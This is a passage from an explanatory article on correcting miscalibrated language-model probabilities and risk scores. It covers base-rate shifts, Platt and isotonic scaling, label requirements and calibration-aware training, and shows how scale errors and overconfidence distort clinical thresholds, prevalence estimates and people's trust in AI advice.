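$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r'_i=\bar y,\qquad \ln\frac{r'_i}{1-r'_i}=\ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}+c .$$

The mean rises steadily with $c$, so there is only one solution, and a computer can find it by trial and error. For judge B the solution is $-\ln 3$, exactly the right correction, and the calculation doesn't use the assumed base rate. The method also avoids the double counting in the lung cancer example. If the scores are already right for the heavier smokers, the mean of those scores equals the higher cancer rate, so the shift is zero.

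The result is the same constant that medical researchers get when they estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1. That calculation uses individual outcomes only through their total, so the base rate is enough. However, the constant does not correct overconfidence. If judge C gives equal numbers of scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its scores must be shifted by −1.56. The mean is then right, but the scores become 0.65, 0.17 and 0.02, while the outcome occurs in 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. The lowest score was correct before the shift and is now too low by a factor of four.

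Users could also state the base rate in the prompt, but the evidence that this works for real cases is indirect. In *OptimismBench*, models repeated a stated rate correctly when the prompt contained no other evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues conveyed the death rate only roughly, through random example patients, which sometimes made calibration worse. Calculating the correction afterwards doesn't depend on how the model uses a stated rate. A user who does both should match the mean score instead of applying the Bayes formula, because the model may already have taken the stated rate into account.

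### Corrections without labels or a base rate

If even the base rate is unknown, only the model's own output is left to work with. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested what can be done with that output. Typed decision models return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. One of them is Jev, which the company behind it describes as calibrated. On ordinary test data, Jev's ECE ranged from 0.007 for sorting customer requests to 0.279 for recognising hate speech.

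The researchers resampled the test data to change how common each category was, without changing the texts. They then tried to correct the model's probabilities, using its average prediction on earlier, unlabelled cases as its "implicit prior" and its average prediction on the new cases as a first estimate of the new category frequencies. The procedure adjusts each case's probabilities by the ratio of the estimated frequencies to the implicit prior, as in Bayes' formula. It then averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

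For Jev's judgements of whether financial news was positive, negative or neutral, the results were:

| Correction | ECE after the frequencies changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.107 |
| Procedure starting from the model's average prediction | 0.089 |
| Procedure starting from the true earlier frequencies | 0.172 |
| Content-free prompt | 0.472 |

The true frequencies made things worse because they didn't match Jev's average probabilities. In the earlier data, 59.5% of the sentences were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of only 41%. If the new data have the same mix, a procedure that starts from 59.5% counts the difference from Jev's 41% average as a fall in the share of neutral sentences, and lowers the probability of "neutral" even further. If the procedure starts from 41%, there is no difference to correct and the scores stay the same. The formula therefore has to divide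 by the rate that fits the model's scores, even if that rate differs from the true frequency.

The method corrects for a change in the population but not for a scale error that was there from the start, because a model whose scores have always been too high gives it a misleading reference point. When the frequencies had not changed, the method left Jev's calibration error almost the same. On hate speech with changed frequencies, it reduced Jev's ECE only from 0.271 to 0.254. The ECE fell to 0.071 when Iqbal and colleagues fitted a temperature and a constant for each category to labelled examples before applying the method.

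The content-free method replaces the text with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and divides the model's usual probabilities by the ones it gives for the meaningless text. Estienne and colleagues point out that this method implicitly assumes all the answers are equally common. If a disease has a base rate of 10%, the correct probability for a patient with no description is 10%. The method would treat that probability as bias and change every correct estimate of 10% to 50%.

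In the tests by Iqbal and colleagues, correcting with an empty prompt made every model that had not trained on the task less accurate on both financial news and hate speech. Jev also returns probabilities of exactly zero for some options, and dividing by numbers close to zero produced correction factors that differed by a factor of up to a million. An empty prompt may also be a poor guide to how a model treats real cases, because in the census study the tuned Mixtral model's mean score changed a lot with the number of facts in the prompt.

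Each case in these experiments had at least three possible answers, and the ECE measured confidence in the favoured answer. The experiments are therefore a better test of the correction procedures than of scale errors in yes-or-no risks.

### Forecasts, and moving to new questions

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested corrections on yes-or-no forecasts about real events. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 1,917 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market, and tested them on 1,614 later ones. They also built a correction of their own, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It is a small language model that reads the question along with another model's forecast and returns a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape, and its mean,

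$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

becomes the corrected forecast. (The full version combines five such curves.)

The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the curve should be. The mean is 0.6 both with $\alpha=30$ and $\beta=20$ and with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, so either outcome fits both curves equally well. But the second curve is much wider, which represents more doubt about the 0.6. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question.

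The last two rows of the table show what happened when they applied the corrections to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi:

| Forecasts | ECE, uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
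| Qwen3-32B on Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B on Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

On the original platforms, isotonic regression did nearly as well as the new calibrator, but Platt scaling left the two Qwen models with almost twice as much calibration error. The calibrator's main advantage over isotonic regression there was in ranking. It raised Claude's AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, while the simple corrections left it almost unchanged. The calibrator can improve ranking because its input includes the question, so it can give different probabilities for two questions with the same initial forecast. It is partly a second forecaster, and reached an AUC of 0.650 without any initial forecast. It was also trained on 7,824 questions, four times as many as the simple corrections.

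On Kalshi, both simple corrections made calibration worse than no correction. Different base rates are a likely reason, although Dai and colleagues don't report them. After Platt scaling, the forecasts of all four models were right 82% or 83% of the time on the original platforms, even though some models ranked events much better than others. That would happen if nearly all the corrected forecasts favoured "no" and about 17% of the events occurred. With the same corrections, forecasts on Kalshi were right only 60% of the time, which suggests that a much larger share of events occurred there. A correction fitted to lower forecasts on the original platforms would then lower them too much on Kalshi.

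Their version of Platt scaling also can't leave good forecasts unchanged, because it applies the straight line to the probability instead of its log-odds. This may be why it raised the ECE of one specially trained forecaster from 0.046 to 0.061.

Even for a single model, a correction applies only to the task it was fitted on. Ren and colleagues found that the same model overpredicted on some datasets and underpredicted on others, so a constant that corrects the predictions on one task can double the error on another. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Zhan and colleagues reworded their question about cancer patients, the predicted risks fell so much that a correction fitted to the first wording would have been far too strong for the second.

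### How many labels are enough

For a constant shift, statistical theory gives a rough answer. With $n$ labelled cases, the standard error of the constant is at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\bar y(1-\bar y)}} ,$$

so rare outcomes require many more cases. The table turns this into the factor by which the corrected odds could still be too high or too low, with 95% confidence:

| Base rate | 100 labelled cases | 1,000 labelled cases |
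|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 4.1 | 1.6 |

These are best cases, and the uncertainty grows when the scores vary a lot. With a base rate of 10%, a hundred cases are enough to detect that a model's odds are five times too high, but not to correct them precisely. With a base rate of 2%, only about two in a hundred cases have the outcome. Fitting a slope as well requires more data and well-spread scores.

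Experiments with a related problem also suggest that the first hundred labels matter most. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, corrected the grades from 1 to 5 that language models gave to other models' answers, using human grades as labels. With 100 labels, the error was typically about 2% higher than with all of them, and with 200 there was almost no difference. The corrections left the ranking of the answers unchanged. Success depended more on the dataset than on the method. No method did well on a benchmark whose grading rules changed from item to item, and Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each task. The figure of 100 may not apply to risk scores, however, because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a grade.

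A small labelled sample is more useful when there are also many unlabelled cases. The base rate can be estimated by taking the model's mean score over all the cases and adding the average error (outcome minus score) in a random labelled sample. Suppose the mean score of 10,000 patients is 0.34. In a random sample of 100 of them, the mean score is 0.36 and 27% have the disease. The scores in the sample are too high by 0.09 on average, so the estimated base rate is 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25.

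The estimate has no systematic error even if the scores are poor, but it is less precise if they are on the wrong scale. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) therefore propose first using the labelled sample to correct the scores, in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*. They prove that, in large samples, isotonic regression makes the estimate at least as precise as any other correction that keeps the order of the scores.

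With enough labels, it makes more sense to train a classifier on them than to correct a language model. Iqbal and colleagues found that the number needed varies widely by task. On hate speech, where Jev was weak, a standard text classifier overtook it with between 100 and 250 labels. On customer requests with 150 possible meanings, the classifier was not clearly better than Jev even with 14,939 labels.

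### Training for better probabilities

Developers can also train the language model itself to give better probabilities. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRIAGE* for predictions of death and sepsis from hospital records. They first showed that reasoning made the token probabilities extreme. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, its lowest confidence for any of 3,228 patients was 0.9998. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, which the answer repeated.

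They built their own system on a small Qwen base model. It writes one set of reasons for each outcome, then gives its answer without first stating a verdict. They first trained it to imitate example explanations that ended with the true outcome. They then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to higher scores for patients with the outcome than for those without it, while a separate penalty trained the final probability on the true outcome. Across five datasets, this second stage reduced the mean ECE from 0.180 to 0.038.

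Part of this improvement may come simply from changing the proportion of patients with the outcome in the training batches. In the first stage, half the patients in each batch had the outcome, although the real rates were between 4% and 18%. A model that learns well from such batches learns a base rate of 50%. At a true rate of 14%, its odds would be about six times too high, so a patient with a real risk of 14% would get a score of 0.5. The second stage used roughly the real proportions, so it could undo this scale error. The ranking of patients hardly changed, with mean AUC rising from 0.868 to 0.873, which fits this explanation. Dividing the first-stage odds by the known factor would show how much of the gain requires reinforcement learning.

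Fine-tuning on a task can also create overconfidence, which then needs its own correction. Estienne and colleagues found that fitting the correction to the same examples as the fine-tuning achieves nothing, because the model is already well calibrated on examples it has trained on. They instead fine-tune on 70% of the examples and fit the correction to the other 30%. They then fine-tune a new copy of the model on all the examples and apply the same correction to it.

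Better calibration from training doesn't always carry over to other tasks either. Iqbal and colleagues compared Nimble-9B, a model trained specifically to make decisions, with the Qwen model it was made from. The extra training reduced the ECE from 0.078 to 0.035 on one set of requests to a home assistant, but raised it from 0.168 to 0.263 on financial news. In the forecasting study by Dai and colleagues, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on the outcomes of past events had an ECE of 0.046 on the original platforms, less than half that of the ordinary version. On Kalshi, its ECE was 0.159, compared with 0.097 for the ordinary version.

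## Decisions based on the numbers

Correcting a model's scores takes data that many users lack, but some decisions don't need correct scores. A clinic that offers a hundred scans to the people with the highest scores will choose the same people despite a scale error or overconfidence, because neither changes the order.

Ranking patients by the model's stated probabilities is only safe when the whole list covers one disease and uses one prompt. If a hospital ranks patients with two diseases together, and the model overpredicts one disease and underpredicts the other, patients with the first disease move ahead of patients with the second. Rewording the prompt halfway through the list could have a similar effect. If the hospital scans the top hundred patients, the cutoff may fall inside a large group with the same stated probability. The ranking also can't show whether a hundred is the right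 number of scans.

### Acting above a threshold

When there is no fixed number of places, the decision depends on what each mistake costs. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm (acting when the outcome would not have occurred) and $M$ the cost of a miss. For a person with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)F$ on average and not acting costs $pM$. Acting is therefore better when

$$(1-p)F<pM,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

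*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example from cancer care. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

If the model triples the odds, like judge B from the opening section, a score of 0.2 (odds of 0.25) corresponds to real odds of 0.083, or a real risk of 7.7%. Doctors who trust the scores will perform the procedure on people with real risks between 7.7% and 20%, who would be better off without it. At a real risk of 10%, the average harm is 0.9 with the procedure and 0.4 with waiting, where 1 is the harm of a false alarm.

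Judge A has no scale error but a slope of 0.5, so when it gives a risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, the real odds are √0.25 = 0.5 and the real risk is 33%. Doctors will now withhold the procedure from people with real risks between 20% and 33%. At a real risk of 30%, the expected loss is 1.2 from waiting and 0.7 from the procedure. Users of the first model act too often and users of the second too rarely, although both apply the same threshold.

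The next table gives the real risk of a person whose score is exactly at the threshold, including for judge C, which makes both errors:

| Threshold | Judge B (scale error) | Judge A (overconfidence) | Judge C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 67% | 40% |

Overprediction causes too much action at every threshold, while overconfidence causes too little action at thresholds below 0.5 and too much at thresholds above it. Thresholds are low when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in most screening, so in those cases an overconfident model will mainly fail to flag people who need help.

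At a threshold of 0.1, judge C's two errors cancel, and its decisions are as good as its ranking allows. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that if higher scores go with higher event rates, a score gives the best decisions at a threshold if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. Correcting only one of the errors can therefore make decisions worse. If a user removes only judge C's scale error, by dividing the odds by 3, the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a real risk of 16%. If the user removes only the overconfidence, it corresponds to 3.6%.

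### When ignoring the model is better

Medical researchers often judge such decisions by their net benefit. With $n$ patients and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

When net benefit is calculated at a threshold of 0.2, four false alarms cancel out one case found. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks for comparing a model with treating everybody or nobody. Using the model is better than treating nobody only if the outcome rate among people with predicted probabilities above the threshold is higher than the threshold. It is better than treating everybody only if the rate among people with probabilities below the threshold is lower than the threshold.

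A model that ranks patients well can still fail the first check, as happened with the brain haemorrhage patients in Taiwan. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant gave some of them a risk of death of 0.5 or more, but only 35% of that group died. If a treatment were worthwhile only for patients more likely to die than not, using these scores to decide whom to treat would do more harm than treating nobody. The scores would still be a good guide to which ten patients to see first.

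Hoessly explains that overprediction is most likely to make a model worse than treating nobody when the threshold is above the base rate. Underprediction is most likely to make a model worse than treating everybody when the threshold is below the base rate. Suppose everyone's real risk is between 25% and 40% and the threshold is 20%, so everyone should be treated. A model that gives a third of the real odds would score everyone between 10% and 18%, and nobody would be treated.

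*Calibration* points out that a formula with a lower AUC can be more useful if it is better calibrated. The paper also describes using predictions without a decision threshold, to tell couples how likely fertility treatment is to give them a child. An overestimate gives them false hope, however well the formula ranks couples by their chances.

Overprediction can also look like an advantage. In the Turkish study of brain haemorrhage, GPT-5.5 Thinking was less likely than the specialists to give a low risk to patients who went on to develop the complication. Ay and colleagues attribute this to caution, since the model also gave fewer low risks to patients who stayed well. Its net benefit was about the same as the specialists' over low and moderate thresholds. Some extra caution may be justified for a serious complication that doctors can treat, but that depends on how harmful each kind of error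 is and should be reflected in the threshold. If the probabilities are inflated instead, a doctor who has already chosen a low threshold will apply the extra caution twice.

### Fixed cut-offs and changing base rates

Researchers who compare models at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 can mistake a shift in the scores for skill. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) reports an example from its own results. The researchers asked language models how strongly factors such as blood sugar should affect the risk of diabetes, and used the answers to guide a logistic regression. The regression produced the probabilities, so the example does not test a language model's own risk scores.

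Langseth and colleagues fitted the regression to patients aged up to 29, of whom 21% developed diabetes, and tested it on older patients, of whom about 50% did. At a cut-off of 0.5, the language models' advice seemed to raise the F1 score by 0.089. F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. But the base rate was more than twice as high among the older patients, so any model that gave higher probabilities would have found more of the cases. When the cut-off was set separately for each version, using only the younger patients' data, the advantage disappeared. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raised the F1 score of the version without advice by 0.166, nearly twice the gain that had seemed to come from the advice.

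A language model that overpredicts could likewise score well on a test where the outcome is common, and then much worse in a clinic where it is rare. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating medical models with a measure that reflects calibration, changes in the base rate, and how serious false positives are relative to false negatives. Accuracy treats both mistakes as equally serious and applies to only one base rate. The AUC, they argue, describes how the model would perform if it were already perfectly calibrated. They instead use a version of the log score, the logarithmic penalty that developers also use to train language models. They adjust it for how serious each mistake is and average it over the range of base rates that a clinic might plausibly face.

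The range of expected base rates also determines which scores need to be accurate. Suppose a model is calibrated for a population where half the people have a disease. A clinic uses it with a decision threshold of 0.2 and expects a base rate between 10% and 30%. By Bayes' rule, the equivalent cut-off on the model's original scores is 0.69 for a base rate of 10% and 0.37 for 30%. Errors in scores between these two values can change decisions, but errors in scores of 0.05 or 0.95 can do so only if they are large enough to move the score into that range.

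Like the base-rate formula, the proposal assumes that only the share of sick people changes, not their characteristics. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable for diagnosing a disease that someone already has, but note that predicting when something will happen often requires other methods. This limits the proposal's usefulness for many of the risks people ask language models about, such as death within 90 days.

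### Estimating how common something is

Some users don't care about individual cases. A researcher might score 10,000 survey respondents and average the scores to estimate how many have high incomes. The average of $n$ scores with a signed calibration error of $b$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} .$$

Adding cases shrinks the second term but not the first. For judge B's tested patients, $b$ is 0.09 and $\sigma$ is about 0.37. Going from 100 patients to 10,000 lowers the typical error only from 0.097 to 0.090, so the larger sample mostly makes the researcher more certain of a wrong estimate.

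Overconfidence distorts an average less if the scores that are too high balance the ones that are too low, as they do for judge A's tested patients. They usually don't balance for rare outcomes. For example, if judge A gives everyone in a group a score of 0.1, the average score is 0.1, but 25% of the group have the outcome.

Counting "yes" answers instead of averaging scores has a similar problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse it for language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. Write $q_1$ for the share of real positives that the model labels positive, $q_0$ for the share of real negatives that it labels negative, and $\theta$ for the true share of positives. The expected share of positive labels is then

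$$q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

In one example, the model accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. If it marks 30% of a large set as right, the best estimate is that none of the answers in the set are right. Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected share. For judge B, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.9, and 30% of the patients score above 0.5, so the corrected share is (0.3 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.25, which matches the true share.

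The two rates have to be estimated from labelled cases, so the number of labelled cases limits the precision of the result. In the same example, Lee and colleagues calculate that getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points would take about 200 labelled answers, even with an unlimited number of unlabelled ones. Unlike adding the average error from a labelled sample, this method works when the labelled cases come from a population with a different share of positives, provided the two rates are the same in both populations.

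Repeating the question has the same limits as adding cases. If a model's forecasts are 12 points too high on average and single answers vary by about 4 points around that level, one answer has a typical error of 12.6 points and the average of ten has 12.1. Answers may vary even less than this. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same reasoning questions five times. Fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, and the stated confidence stayed nearly the same. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) also concludes that asking for several estimates does not correct bias in every case. Adding other models doesn't help if they all err in the same direction, as the three forecasters on the Metaculus questions did.

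### Advice with a number attached

Most people who ask a chatbot for a probability read it and make up their minds without applying a formula. To study this kind of judgment, Sun and colleagues asked people to answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and state how sure they were. Some participants then saw a language model's answer, either alone or with the model's confidence, and could revise their own answer and confidence. A control group could revise theirs without seeing any of the model's output.

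On their own, people were right about 66% of the time and 70% sure. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points and their confidence by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone. People who were unsure at first changed most. When they saw both the answer and the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1.

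The models' stated confidence was so high that Sun and colleagues had to count 80% to 90% as low. Answers in that range made people more overconfident without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues also show with an economic model that people who stake more on an answer as they become surer of it can end up worse off, even though they are right more often.

People may overrate a model's answers even when it gives no probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a model's explanations, without seeing its token probabilities, and judged how likely its answers were to be right. Their judgements were much worse calibrated than those probabilities, mainly because they trusted the model's multiple-choice answers too much.

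Too little confidence also leads to worse decisions. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that an underconfident AI led people to reject correct advice, so they gained less accuracy from it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from a scripted AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 points where the AI gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and by only 2 points where it gave them lower confidence. Because the second condition reversed the order of the labels, the result mainly shows that people benefit when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a model with a scale error or overconfidence can still do. Fregosi and colleagues instead describe the result as an effect of calibration.

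Badly calibrated advice can be better than none. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six real events with the help of a chatbot. One version was instructed to follow the practices of the best human forecasters. Another was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, which should produce both errors discussed here. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. Excluding one unusual question, the gain was 41% with the first version and 29% with the second.

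The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so part of the gain may come from having a more capable assistant. People could also question the chatbot and argue with it, which may have kept them from relying on its least accurate forecasts. This experiment is still the closest of these studies to asking about a real risk, because the others measured confidence in an answer. None of them tested whether people act too often when every risk estimate they get is too high.

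Correcting the number may not be enough if a chatbot then puts it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models the results of simulated predictions and had them choose one of seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability. Supplying the exact figures did not solve the problem. The paper's measure depends mostly on whether the phrases follow the order of the probabilities, so it could miss a scale error in words, such as a model consistently choosing phrases one step too strong.

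### Learning from a cautious classifier

Seeing an AI's probabilities can also affect how people judge later without its help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this in the experiment with 300 novices and images of white blood cells, using an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the classifier's prediction each time. Finally, they judged new cells with no help or feedback.

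One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because the researchers had trained it on human probability judgements. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were below 0.1 or above 0.9 for more than 80% of the cells. A third saw only the predicted category. The first group's average calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, while the other two groups' slopes hardly changed. When someone in the first group said 90%, the cell was cancerous about three times in four, up from two in three.

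Accuracy rose by about three points in all three groups, and the first group was no better than the others at recognising which cells were difficult. Its members had become less certain about everything. They had been far too certain before, so a cautious example moved their confidence in the right direction.

These results do not show that people learn best from badly calibrated language models, because the classifier was underconfident, whereas the token probabilities of tuned language models are often overconfident. The group that saw extreme probabilities did not get worse, but those probabilities matched a very accurate classifier. The paper cites an earlier study in which people's confidence moved towards that of the AI they worked with, and most of those who were already overconfident got worse as a result. Sun and colleagues' results suggest the same effect, although they measured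 confidence only while the advice was on the screen.

The experiment also can't show what people learn from a scale error. Half the cells were cancerous, the participants knew this, and the correction changed only how extreme the probabilities were. All testing took place in one session, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

Cautious probabilities are also a poor basis for decisions. If an underconfident model has a slope of 2 and no scale error, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a real risk of 5.9%, so a doctor using the threshold of 0.2 would treat far too many people. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any version changed for teaching.
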